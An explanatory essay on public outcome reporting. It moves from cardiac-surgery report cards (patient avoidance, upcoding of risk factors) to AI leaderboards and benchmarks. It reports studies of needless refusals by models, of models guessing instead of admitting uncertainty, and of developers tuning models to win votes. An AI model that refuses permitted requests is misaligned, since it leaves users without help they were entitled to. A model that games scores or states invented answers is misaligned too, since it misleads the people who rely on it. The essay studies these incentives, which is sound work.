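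*Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* (Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues, 2019) examined 13,043 hospital stays for shock from 2005 to 2011. In New York and Massachusetts, 12.2% of the patients had PCI, compared with 17.0% in five nearby states that did not publish results. Doctors in the reporting states also used pumps that keep blood moving while the heart recovers less often. The adjusted odds of receiving a pump were half as high in those states, but the gap in the share of patients who received one was smaller. Among patients matched for similar characteristics, 32.2% received a pump in the reporting states and 36.4% elsewhere.

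Shock patients in the reporting states were also more likely to die in hospital, but this was not true of those whose shock followed a heart attack. PCI opens blocked arteries, so it can do little for someone whose heart is failing for another reason. Withheld PCI is therefore unlikely to explain most of the extra deaths. Patients in the reporting states also stayed in hospital longer, typically 12 days instead of nine, which left more time for them to die there rather than after discharge.

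The evidence against the claim that public reporting led doctors to avoid high-risk PCI patients comes mostly from registers of patients who received the procedure. Cavender and colleagues (2015) compared more than 1.3 million procedures and found nearly the same average predicted risk in reporting and non-reporting states, with fewer deaths in the reporting states. Such a register doesn't include heart attack patients who never had the procedure.

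Britain began publishing results for individual PCI doctors in 2012. Kelham and colleagues describe their group's study of more than 120,000 patients treated in London between 2005 and 2015. The patients became older and sicker over the period, and more arrived in shock or after a cardiac arrest. The 30-day death rate had been rising, but fell by 35% after publication began. The researchers saw no sign that doctors were avoiding risky patients. They suggest that doctors in the National Health Service may feel less pressure to protect their figures than American doctors, whose patients have more choice of doctor. The study had no comparison group of heart attack patients who did not have PCI, so it would have missed moderate avoidance if the number of very sick patients was rising anyway.

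### Why the studies disagree

Surveys can reveal doctors' motives, which hospital records don't contain, but they don't measure how many patients lost treatment. A surgeon who refused one patient would give the same answer to the New York question as one who refused 20. Doctors who resent report cards may also blame them for decisions they would have made anyway. Records avoid these problems, but most cover only patients who were treated, so they are better at showing who received care than who didn't.

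Avoidance is easier to study in PCI than in bypass surgery, because hospitals register every heart attack patient they admit, including those who don't get PCI. No similar list exists of every patient a surgeon considered for a bypass. This may be partly why the evidence for avoidance looks stronger in PCI.

Cardiologists probably also have more to gain than bypass surgeons from avoiding the sickest patients, because a bypass surgeon's risk is usually spread more evenly across patients. Many PCI patients are stable and face a very small risk of death, while more than 40% of the shock patients in Singh's study died in hospital. Suppose a cardiologist treats 200 patients with an average risk of 1%, which gives two expected deaths. Adding five shock patients with a 40% risk would double the expected deaths to four, so a small error in how the formula treats shock would have a large effect on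 the cardiologist's published rate.

Estimates of avoidance also depend heavily on definitions and on which states are compared. Moscucci and colleagues (2005) compared PCI patients in New York with patients in Michigan, which had no public reporting. In Michigan 2.56% of patients were in shock, nearly seven times the 0.38% in New York. But New York used a stricter definition of shock. When Boyden and colleagues (2015) compared the same two states using a single national register, they found 2.4% in Michigan and 1.6% in New York. New York had stopped publishing results for some shock patients by then, which may also have narrowed the gap.

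Hannan and Chassin, who defended New York's system, had helped to create it, while Burack and Shahian are surgeons, whose profession the reports grade. This doesn't invalidate their data, but the evidence on bypass surgery is open to interpretation, and each side has tended to favour the reading that suits it. Shahian and colleagues are an exception, because they take surgeons' distrust of the reports seriously but conclude that the records show no compelling evidence of avoidance in heart surgery.

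### When declining a patient is appropriate

A refusal can help a patient if a better surgeon then takes the case. Glance and colleagues (2008) found that between 1997 and 1999 New York's riskier bypass patients tended to have surgeons with better results. For each ten-point increase in a patient's risk of death, the surgeon's ratio of observed to expected deaths was lower by 0.034, a small but consistent difference. Dranove and colleagues saw a similar pattern between hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania, where the average severity of bypass patients' illness stayed about the same at teaching hospitals but fell sharply at others. The inexperienced surgeons who refused most often in the 1997 survey may have been right to do so, if more experienced surgeons accepted their patients.

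Not all the movement of patients followed this pattern. Cutler and colleagues found that the patients who left New York's high-mortality hospitals were relatively healthy, so those hospitals were left with a sicker group than before. Healthier patients have more time to shop around for a hospital. The effect of a report may also depend on whether it names hospitals or surgeons. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, argues that a hospital with a single published score has a reason to give its hardest cases to its best surgeons, while a surgeon with a personal score has a reason to refuse those cases.

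Other refusals spare patients a procedure that would not have helped them. The hardest cases are patients who remain unconscious after their hearts have stopped and been restarted. PCI might repair the heart, but doctors often can't tell at that stage whether the brain will recover. A cardiologist who waits may be protecting a published score, making a sound medical judgement, or both.

Overall death rates can help show whether refusals were mostly appropriate. Joynt and colleagues found no difference in overall heart attack deaths between states with and without public reporting. The Incidental Economist interprets this as a sign that doctors may have correctly identified the patients who would not benefit. But a modest amount of harm would be hard to detect in such a comparison. If five in every 100 patients missed PCI, and it would have lowered each one's risk of death by ten percentage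 points, the overall death rate would rise by only half a percentage point.

Waldo and colleagues found that heart attack patients in the reporting states had 21% higher odds of dying in hospital. The odds were 30% higher for patients who didn't have PCI, but 29% lower for those who did. Shahian and colleagues see the result for untreated patients as compelling evidence that avoidance caused harm. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because moving very sick patients from the treated group to the untreated group changes both groups' death rates even if exactly the same patients die.

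Suppose that, of 100 heart attack patients, ten have a 40% chance of dying with or without PCI. Of the other 90, doctors treat 50, of whom two die, and leave 40 untreated, of whom four die. If doctors also treat the ten, the death rate is 10% among both treated and untreated patients. If they don't, it is 4% among the treated and 16% among the untreated, but ten people die either way. Only the higher death rate among all heart attack patients is evidence of real harm, and that figure omits deaths after patients leave hospital.

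## How hospitals changed their records and their care

A surgeon or hospital can improve a published death rate without turning anyone away, either by keeping more patients alive or by recording patients as sicker, which raises the number of deaths that the state's formula predicts. New York's adjusted death rate fell sharply in the first years of its reporting system, and researchers have disagreed ever since about how much of the fall was real and what caused it.

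### Recording patients as sicker

The hypothetical surgeon with 200 patients, four expected deaths and four actual ones had a published rate of 2%. Suppose the surgeon's office starts recording lung disease in 20 more of those patients, including some with little more than a smoker's cough, and the formula adds 1.5 percentage points to each one's risk. Expected deaths rise by 0.3, so the published rate falls to 4 ÷ 4.3 × 2%, or 1.86%. Researchers call this generous recording upcoding. If the office does the same with other conditions and expected deaths reach five, the rate falls to 1.6%, although the same four patients died.

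Upcoding makes honest hospitals and surgeons look worse. New York refits its formula to each year's patients, so the expected deaths across the state add up to the actual number. When upcoding raises expected deaths at some hospitals, expected deaths fall at the others. Upcoding also makes the formula less accurate. As hospitals add mild cases to a category, its estimated risk falls, and a surgeon who operates on someone with severe lung disease gets too little credit for the risk.

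In *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, Green and Wintfeld (1995) compared the conditions that New York's hospitals recorded in 1989, before the first report, with those recorded in 1991. The table shows the percentage of bypass patients recorded with each condition, as given in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017).

| Recorded condition | 1989 | 1991 |
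|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Congestive heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Unstable angina (chest pain that is worsening or comes on at rest) | 14.9% | 21.8% |
| Weakly pumping heart | 18.9% | 22.2% |

Recorded kidney failure among bypass patients became seven times as common in two years, too large a rise to plausibly reflect a real change in the patients. Green and Wintfeld suspected that some hospitals were inflating their expected deaths. Chassin and his colleagues replied that the state had changed its definitions and had found and corrected some under-recording in 1989, and that the figures had been stable since.

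This reply is a better defense of the hospitals' honesty than of the state's results. If hospitals recorded too little illness in 1989, that year's expected deaths were too low and its adjusted death rate was too high. Later years would then look better even if care had stayed the same.

The state's own figures suggest that better or more generous recording could explain at most about half of the apparent improvement. Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's risk-adjusted mortality had fallen by 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. The unadjusted death rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The adjusted rate fell further because expected deaths per patient rose by about a third. If that rise came entirely from changes in recording, the adjusted rate should have fallen only to about 3.3%, a drop about half as large as the one reported.

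The true share was probably smaller, because some of the added illness was real. Shahian and colleagues' summary of Peterson's Medicare data shows that patients over 80 rose from 7% of New York's elderly bypass patients in 1987 to 11% in 1992, and a hospital can't easily exaggerate a patient's age. The limit would be too low, however, if surgeons were turning away enough very sick people to make their remaining patients healthier than before.

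Doctors believed upcoding was common. In the 1997 survey by Burack and colleagues, 40% of New York's heart surgeons named gaming with risk factors as the part of the system that most needed improvement. Most said the surgeon or an employee reported the data, and 45% chose the wrong definition of chronic obstructive lung disease, so some errors were probably innocent. In Narins's later survey about PCI, 88% of the New York cardiologists who responded thought gaming or upcoding was taking place. These answers are better evidence of distrust than of how often upcoding or gaming happened, since doctors rarely see another hospital's forms.

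Upcoding also complicates one of the main arguments that New York's formula was fair. In each of the first four years, hospitals with higher expected mortality tended to have lower adjusted mortality. Shahian and colleagues suggest that the formula protected hospitals that took sicker patients, that those hospitals were better, or both. Generous recording would produce the same pattern, because it raises expected mortality and lowers the adjusted rate.

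Leaving out a death is an even more effective way to cheat. Omitting one of the surgeon's four deaths would cut the published rate by about a quarter. In New York's data, Hannan and colleagues found inflated risk factors and cases where hospitals had left out patients who died. An auditor can catch an omission by comparing the hospital's list with its operating-room log, but a doctor has to read the patient's record to judge whether a condition was severe enough to count. In 2009 Massachusetts had experts check 128 PCI patients whom hospitals had classified as exceptionally high-risk, a category that included people in a coma. The experts agreed with the hospitals on 91 of them.

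Audits can keep most of the data accurate. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, which runs a national database of heart operations, checks a tenth of its participants each year and consistently finds 96–97% of the data accurate. A few errors can still matter if they involve deaths or conditions that the formula weights heavily.

American nursing homes had a similar opportunity. In 2008, Medicare began rating homes from one to five stars, based partly on staffing. Until 2018, it used the staffing levels that homes reported for the two weeks before an inspection, and then it switched to payroll records. Kaiser Health News found that seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, and that the average fall was 12%. The change of method may explain some of the difference. Some homes may also have brought in extra staff when they expected inspectors, in which case their reports were accurate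 for those two weeks but misleading about the rest of the year.

### Whether care improved

Upcoding can't change the unadjusted death rate, and New York's rate kept falling after the recorded conditions had stabilised, reaching 2.15% in 1998. Changes in record-keeping are therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But surgical techniques were improving everywhere, so some of the fall would have happened without report cards.

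Comparisons with other states give conflicting evidence on whether report cards reduced deaths. Among Medicare patients, adjusted mortality after bypass surgery fell by an average of 10.3% a year in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 5.8% in the rest of the country. By 1992 New York had the lowest adjusted rate of any state, according to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*. But Cutler and colleagues note that Ghali and colleagues (1997) found no significant difference between New York's decline from 1990 to 1992 and that of Massachusetts, which had no report cards at the time. Massachusetts may have been an unusually strong state to compare with, but its record suggests that hospitals could improve quickly without published report cards.

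Even if New York's programme saved lives, publication may not have been the reason. Hospitals also received detailed data about their own patients and began programmes to improve care. Shahian, Normand and colleagues (2001), in *Cardiac surgery report cards*, concluded that it was unclear whether public disclosure or these internal programmes had lowered mortality, and noted that deaths had also fallen in states without quality monitoring. In Ontario, most of the improvement came while hospitals were still receiving their results confidentially.

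The evidence is stronger for the hospitals that New York singled out. Cutler and colleagues followed hospitals from 1991 to 1999 and found that adjusted mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points in the year after a hospital first received a high-mortality mark. These hospitals had averaged 3.82% before the mark, so the fall was almost a third. The estimated reduction was about the same in the second and third years, then became smaller and was no longer statistically significant.

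Chance probably explains part of this fall. The state is most likely to give a hospital a high-mortality mark after an unlucky year, and an unlucky hospital will usually do better later whatever it changes. Hospitals with low-mortality marks should also have slipped back, but their rates rose by only 0.2–0.3 points. The published results were also two or three years old, so rates should already have partly returned to normal when the mark appeared. It therefore seems likely that the high-mortality hospitals really improved, though perhaps by less than 1.2 points. Upcoding may also explain some of the fall, because Cutler and colleagues relied on the conditions that the hospitals had recorded.

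The broadest estimate comes from *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016), which reviewed 27 studies of public reporting, most of them American and many about heart care. Ten of the studies had enough data on overall mortality to combine. Across those ten, patients were 15% less likely to die where or when results were public (relative risk 0.85), with a margin of error from 8% to 21%, but the individual studies disagreed widely.

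A 15% reduction would be a large benefit, but many of the 27 studies were not designed to isolate the effect of publication. Fourteen compared the same hospitals before and after reporting began, so their estimates could include improvements that would have happened anyway. For example, mortality fell for several conditions after Cleveland hospitals began publishing death rates, but Clough and colleagues (2002) found that it fell about as fast in the rest of Ohio.

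Some of the review's entries are also unreliable. It attributes New York's statewide death rates to a study of a single hospital. It also counts a study as favourable to public reporting because patients of highly rated surgeons were less likely to die. That finding supports the accuracy of the ratings but doesn't show that publishing them improved care. In 2026, Leivaditis and colleagues more cautiously described the gains as modest and limited to certain outcomes.

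### Surgeons left even though patients stayed

Jha and Epstein (2006) conducted the study of highly rated surgeons, *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system*. They used data from 1989 to 2002 and found that the latest available report would have helped a patient choose. Adjusted mortality was 1.58% for patients of the top tenth of surgeons and 3.20% for patients of the bottom tenth, according to MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share*. Yet hospitals and surgeons did not gain a larger share of patients after good results or lose share after bad ones.

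Most patients probably never heard about the report cards from their doctors. When researchers surveyed New York's cardiologists using data from 2011, 94% knew about the report cards, but 71% had never discussed them with a patient. Only a quarter said the report cards had a moderate or substantial effect on their referrals.

Other researchers did find that some patients responded. Cutler found that hospitals lost some patients when they were marked as having high mortality. Mukamel and colleagues compared which surgeons Medicare patients used in 1991 and 1992, just before and after the surgeons' names became public. Patients became more likely to choose surgeons with low published death rates, and paid less attention to price and years of experience, according to the Commonwealth Fund, which supported the study. These findings are consistent with Jha and Epstein's if the effects were too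 small or brief to change market shares over a decade. Highly rated surgeons may also have had no room for more patients.

The change in surgeons' careers was clearer. After a report came out, 20% of the surgeons in the worst-performing quarter stopped performing bypass surgery in New York, compared with 5% of the others. Jha and Epstein tried to contact the 31 who had stopped. Of the 25 they could trace, nine had retired, seven had moved into jobs that didn't involve treating patients, and nine were performing bypass surgery in other states.

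The reports did not cause all of these departures. The surgeons' median age was 61, and ten of the 18 who answered questions said that the report card had not influenced their decision. Surgeons nearing retirement might have had worse results and been more likely to leave anyway. But some of the others may have left because of their ratings, and surgeons have little reason to admit that they were driven out. The departure of the nine who moved could also lower New York's death rate while raising the rate in the states that received them, which makes it harder to claim that New York's report cards saved lives.

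If few patients acted on the reports, something else must explain why hospitals and surgeons responded. Campanella and colleagues describe two explanations that don't depend on lost business. Doctors may want to correct a fault once they know about it, and hospitals may want to protect their reputations. Dziuban and colleagues (1994) studied one New York hospital that improved after a poor report, and argued that it acted out of concern for its patients and its reputation. A surgeon can also lose the confidence of colleagues or an employer without losing referrals.

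AI developers have reputations to protect too, among investors, journalists and the researchers they hope to hire. A developer may therefore change its model to win votes even if hardly any customers choose a chatbot by its leaderboard rank.

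## What a refusal or an "I don't know" costs a model

A developer gains from making its model less cautious only as much as voters and tests penalize caution. Voters on Chatbot Arena penalized it heavily. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 battles in which the user typed a single prompt and then voted. The paper doesn't date the votes, but the site opened in 2023 and the paper appeared in January 2025, so the votes come from 2023 or 2024 and concern models that developers have since replaced.

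### How voters treat refusals

Arena's data don't mark which answers are refusals. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a small language model, which sorted the rest into five classes. On answers held back for testing, its labels matched the hand labels 88% of the time.

| Kind of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
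| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a warning about the model's limits | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |

Ethical refusals won 8% of their battles, and only 4% when the other model gave a normal answer. They often tied, probably because both models sometimes refused the same prompt. Technical refusals, which cite a lack of ability or information, are the closest thing in these data to "I don't know". Users penalized them about half as much as ethical refusals.

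Warnings lower a model's win rate much less than refusals do. Answers with an ethical warning won slightly more often overall than normal answers, but partly because many of their opponents had refused outright. Against normal answers, they won 27% of the time.

Models that refuse often might also be weaker in other ways, which would make refusals look worse than they are. Pasch therefore ran a regression that controlled for the model, what its opponent did, and the length of both answers. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32. The figures for technical refusals were 21 and 16.

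Users penalized refusals less when the prompt was plainly objectionable. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags violence, hate, illegal activity and similar content. Ethical refusals won 11% of battles on flagged prompts and 7% on the others. They did best on hate (17%, though on only 41 answers) and illegal activity (15%), and worst on sexual or violent content (5%), most of which would have been legal.

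The wording of a refusal also mattered. Among ethical refusals, those one standard deviation longer won nine percentage points more often, and those that stayed closer to the subject of the prompt did slightly better. A longer refusal can include a reason or a legal alternative, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites several user studies in which people preferred such refusals to a bare denial. A developer can thus recover some votes by refusing more politely, without answering prompts it would rather refuse. Many developers still have room to improve. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 3,200 responses and found that most of the models it tested justify their refusals on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the user.

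More recent data give little indication of the penalty's size. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, studied 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. They counted refusals only on disputed political and historical questions, where models refused in 22 of 2,316 answers (1%), mostly about China, and they did not report how voters judged those refusals. Because these questions were contentious rather than dangerous, the count also doesn't show how often models in 2025 refused to help with, say, malicious software. Pasch's figures remain the fullest measurement, though voters today may be more or less forgiving.

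AI judges rate ethical refusals much more favourably than people do. Developers and benchmark operators now often use one model to grade another's answers, so Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same battles that users had judged. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama. They lost 50% and 58% of the time, about as often as with users (51%). The AI judges differed from users mainly in declaring far fewer ties, and for ethical refusals the missing ties became wins. But after the same kind of adjustment as before, GPT-4o penalised technical refusals as heavily as users did, and Llama penalised them more heavily.

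Pasch takes no position on who is right. One plausible explanation is that developers train the AI judges to refuse harmful requests themselves, but the study didn't test this. The penalty for refusing depends on who is judging, so a leaderboard with AI judges would put less pressure on developers to cut refusals. It might also reward some refusals that no user wanted.

### The cost in ranking points

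Suppose a model gives ethical refusals in 2% of its battles, and would have won those battles at the normal rate if it had answered. Its overall win rate then falls by:

0.02 × (36% − 8%) = 0.56 percentage points

Between two evenly matched models, one percentage point of win rate equals about seven points on Arena's scale. If every win lost to refusals goes to the rival, the refusals lower the model's score by about 4 points. If those wins become ties, and a tie counts as half a win, the drop is about 2 points. With the loss and tie rates Pasch observed, the drop is about 3 points.

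A few points can change a model's rank near the top of the table. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, Arena's overall top ten for the week to 6 September 2026 scored between 1,492 and 1,507 points. The ninth model had 1,493, and either 2 or 4 extra points would have moved it up to seventh. These differences are within the margins of error, which ranged from 3 to 11 points. Chance could have moved the model as far, but how often the model refuses is something its developer can change.

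The estimate's 2% is invented, though it is close to the 2.7% in Pasch's data. The penalty might have changed since 2024, and Pasch's regression implies a bigger one, worth nearly 5 points. Arena's style control should make the penalty smaller, because refusals are usually short and the correction partly offsets the disadvantage of short answers. The calculation also assumes that Arena doesn't adjust for refusals separately, though it could. Refusals lower a model's rank only if it refuses more often than its rivals.

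Most of the lost points come from refusals that users were right to mark down. OpenAI's tool flagged 30% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. Many of the rest were requests for light-hearted jokes or for help cheating in a video game. If the same proportions apply here, unflagged prompts account for about three of the four points and flagged prompts for about one. The tool is a rough guide, since it flags some legal material and misses some harmful requests. Still, a developer could gain most of the points at little risk to anyone by stopping only the needless refusals. Also helping with dangerous requests would add about one point, but refusing less of everything is easier and earns all four.

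Strict safeguards can also coexist with a high rank, as they did for Claude Fable 5, the model in first place that September. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. A flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. Either a weaker model answered it or the user got a refusal. Probably few Arena visitors ask about these subjects, and the weaker model may have answered some who did.

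### When the voters are doctors

Ordinary users often can't tell whether an answer is dangerous. Experts should do better, and *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. The study used MOOVE, a platform where clinicians read two anonymous answers to a medical question and choose the better one. They also rate answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other criteria. A rating of −1 or −2 counts as a failure, meaning the answer could mislead someone or endanger a patient. More than 730 clinicians in at least 28 countries made 26,804 choices between the answers of 13 models.

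Elhassan and colleagues turned the choices into Bradley–Terry scores and compared them with the failure rates. The table shows the top four and bottom two of the 12 models for which they published both.

| Place by preference | Model | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-OSS 120B | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| 3 | DeepSeek-Chat | 5.0% | 3.3% |
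| 4 | GPT-5 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| 12 | GPT-4o | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The clinicians' favourite had the highest rate of harmlessness failures of all 12 models, and the model in eleventh place had the second-lowest. Across the 12, the order by preference and the order by harmlessness are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.06. (A chart in the paper gives −0.64, which the published failure rates do not reproduce.)

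This comparison between models is weak evidence because the models did not all answer the same questions. Some models, including GPT-4o, had to interpret images such as electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and about 90% of answers to the image questions failed on accuracy or harmlessness. A model given many of these questions would look more dangerous than one given only written questions. Elhassan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a safety ranking.

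Better evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician rated both answers. Clinicians chose the more harmful answer in only 4.0% of these comparisons and the less accurate one in 2.1%. When the harmlessness scores differed, they chose the less harmful answer about 93% of the time. In 46% of comparisons, the chosen answer scored no better on harmlessness, which the paper presents as a serious gap, but nearly all of these were ties, as expected when both answers are safe.

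Those figures support a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Clinicians who notice that one answer is more dangerous almost always vote against it, though rating and voting together may have made their judgements more consistent. But a large share of votes are based on something other than danger, and a ranking built from all the votes combines both kinds.

To find out what else influenced the clinicians' votes, Elhassan and colleagues compared how well different features predicted them. On a scale where zero means no better than chance, ratings of harmlessness and accuracy scored 0.55. Length, clarity and completeness scored 0.59, and all the features together scored 0.73, so the two groups overlap a great deal. The paper calls the second group surface features. That description fits length but not completeness, because a medical answer that leaves out a warning sign is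 unsafe.

Refusing, or referring the case elsewhere for care, barely predicted votes (0.0002). The models rarely did either, and most questions on a platform for clinicians are legitimate, so voters had little to punish. Models failed on harmlessness about 15 percentage points more often when the case description was long, but they refused no more often on those cases. Caution would have been most useful there, and there is no evidence in this study that votes had discouraged it.

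Elhassan and colleagues then built an adjusted ranking. They reversed the vote whenever a clinician preferred one answer but scored the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, and recalculated all the scores. Several of the more cautious models moved up, and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down. In the comparisons with full ratings, the rule would reverse only about 4–6% of the votes. That small number of reversals changed the order, which suggests that some of the models had very similar scores. An operator who collects safety ratings alongside votes can use this method to count unsafe answers against a model without throwing votes away, although the uneven mix of cases affects the adjusted order as much as the original one.

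### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Voters are also unreliable judges of whether an answer is correct. Jung and colleagues looked at 2,143 mathematics problems from Arena on which two AI graders agreed about both answers. When exactly one answer was right, voters picked it 74% of the time. An answer key would have identified the right answer in the remaining cases, but most tests scored with an answer key reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why with simple arithmetic.

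Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, while a model that abstains scores 0, so guessing scores higher whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so on an ordinary test guessing still scores higher on average than answering "I don't know".

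Abstaining can have a large effect on a model's ranking. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets ten of them right on average, and scores 70. It ranks higher even though it has no more knowledge and would give 30 false answers to a person who relied on it.

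Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade answers on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

They propose telling the model in advance how sure it should be. If *t* is the required confidence, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then:

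p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the paper's formula gives a penalty of 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points, though the paper prints 2.

| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Under the new rule, the abstaining model from the example still scores 60, while its rival scores 70 − 30 × 3, or −20. Exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. The new element is stating the threshold in the question. Developers can fairly dispute whether a hidden penalty should be 1 or 9, and a model tuned for one value will do badly at another. When the penalty is stated, the same model can do well at every value by adjusting how readily it answers.

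Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to adopt this, and doubt that adding more tests for invented facts would help. A model that does well on one honesty test but scores lower on nine accuracy tests still looks worse overall.

Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, and a developer has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' errors. Their arithmetic is still right, but it can't show how much of the guessing in real models comes from chasing benchmark scores. The authors themselves say that part of the problem starts earlier. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong before any further training. Scoring influences the later training, when the developer decides whether to teach the model to admit that it doesn't know.

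Some researchers already use the same penalty in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) starts from a method that gives the model a reward for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a fixed penalty for an error. If the reward and penalty are both 1, the model does best by answering only when it is more than 50% sure. Developers therefore know how to train a model to abstain, but that model would lose places on an ordinary accuracy ranking.

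Ethical refusals also lower a model's score on these tests. Unlike indexes that score refusals directly, an accuracy test treats a model that won't answer the same as one that can't. When the testing company Vals AI gave Claude Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, the model's safeguards blocked many of them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second when a weaker Claude model answered the blocked questions, but scored 55.56% and came 94th when each refusal counted as a failure. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because most of that index doesn't cover the screened subjects. Most of the refusals were probably needless, since these were exam questions, but correctly blocking a dangerous question would have lowered the score just as much.

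### What changes when wrong answers lose points

Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and abstaining leaves the score unchanged. The final score ranges from −100 to 100. In Kalai's terms, this is a penalty of 1, so answering is worthwhile when a model is more than 50% confident.

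Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) report in *AA-Omniscience* that only three leading models scored above zero when the test appeared in November 2025. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero and beaten all the others. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, at 39%. But when GPT-5 didn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time instead of abstaining, so its score was about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, got only 16% right but gave a wrong answer in just 26% of the remaining cases, so it scored higher than GPT-5, at about −6.

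The same thing has since happened at the top of the table. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, with 57% correct. It was only third on the combined score, with 20 points against 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, because it got about 37% of the questions wrong. But models that abstain more often don't always score higher. In June, Claude Fable 5 took first place with 40 points, mainly because it got more answers right, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

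In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and published *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on this version, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score. We can roughly estimate from the published figures how each model got its result and what would happen under other penalties.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
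| Correct answers | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong answers | about 22% | about 5% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | about 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (the published score) | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes Fable 5.1 once a wrong answer loses more than about half a point. The last row is hypothetical, because a model told about the heavier penalty might abstain more often. Fable 5.1 is more useful to someone who can easily check the answers, since it gets more of them right, but 22 false answers in every 100 may be too many for someone who can't. A ranking based on accuracy alone would put Fable 5.1 first for both users.

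The test seems hard to game by memorising it. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the others private, and across 86 models the scores on the two sets were almost identical. The hallucination rate, which it publishes alongside the combined score, is easier to exploit. This rate is the share of a model's non-correct responses that were wrong answers rather than abstentions or partly right ones. A tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, ranked first on an earlier version of that list, at 1%. Any model can reach such a rate by declining nearly every question, though its combined score would then be about zero.

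## How models are tuned and selected to win votes

A developer can raise a model's ranking without improving its knowledge or reasoning. Making the model refuse less often gains only a few points by itself, while changing how its answers look can gain more. The developer can also train the model on the prompts and votes that a leaderboard collects, or enter many versions of it and publish only the best.

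### Length, formatting and tone

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured which traits of an answer are associated with winning on Chatbot Arena. They took 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024, used an AI model to judge which of the two answers showed more of each trait, and compared its judgements with the votes. On their scale, 1 means voters always chose the answer with more of the trait, −1 means they always chose the other answer, and 0 means the trait made no difference.

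Structured formatting scored 0.17 and length 0.16, both higher than factual correctness at 0.11. A confident tone scored 0.10. Refusing scored −0.05, as did admitting uncertainty or limitations. Those two figures look mild beside the heavy losses Pasch found for refusals because the scale also reflects how often the two answers differ on a trait, and most battles contain no refusal.

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, had already tried to separate style from substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added a term to the Bradley–Terry regression:

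probability that A beats B = sigmoid(Xβ + Zγ)

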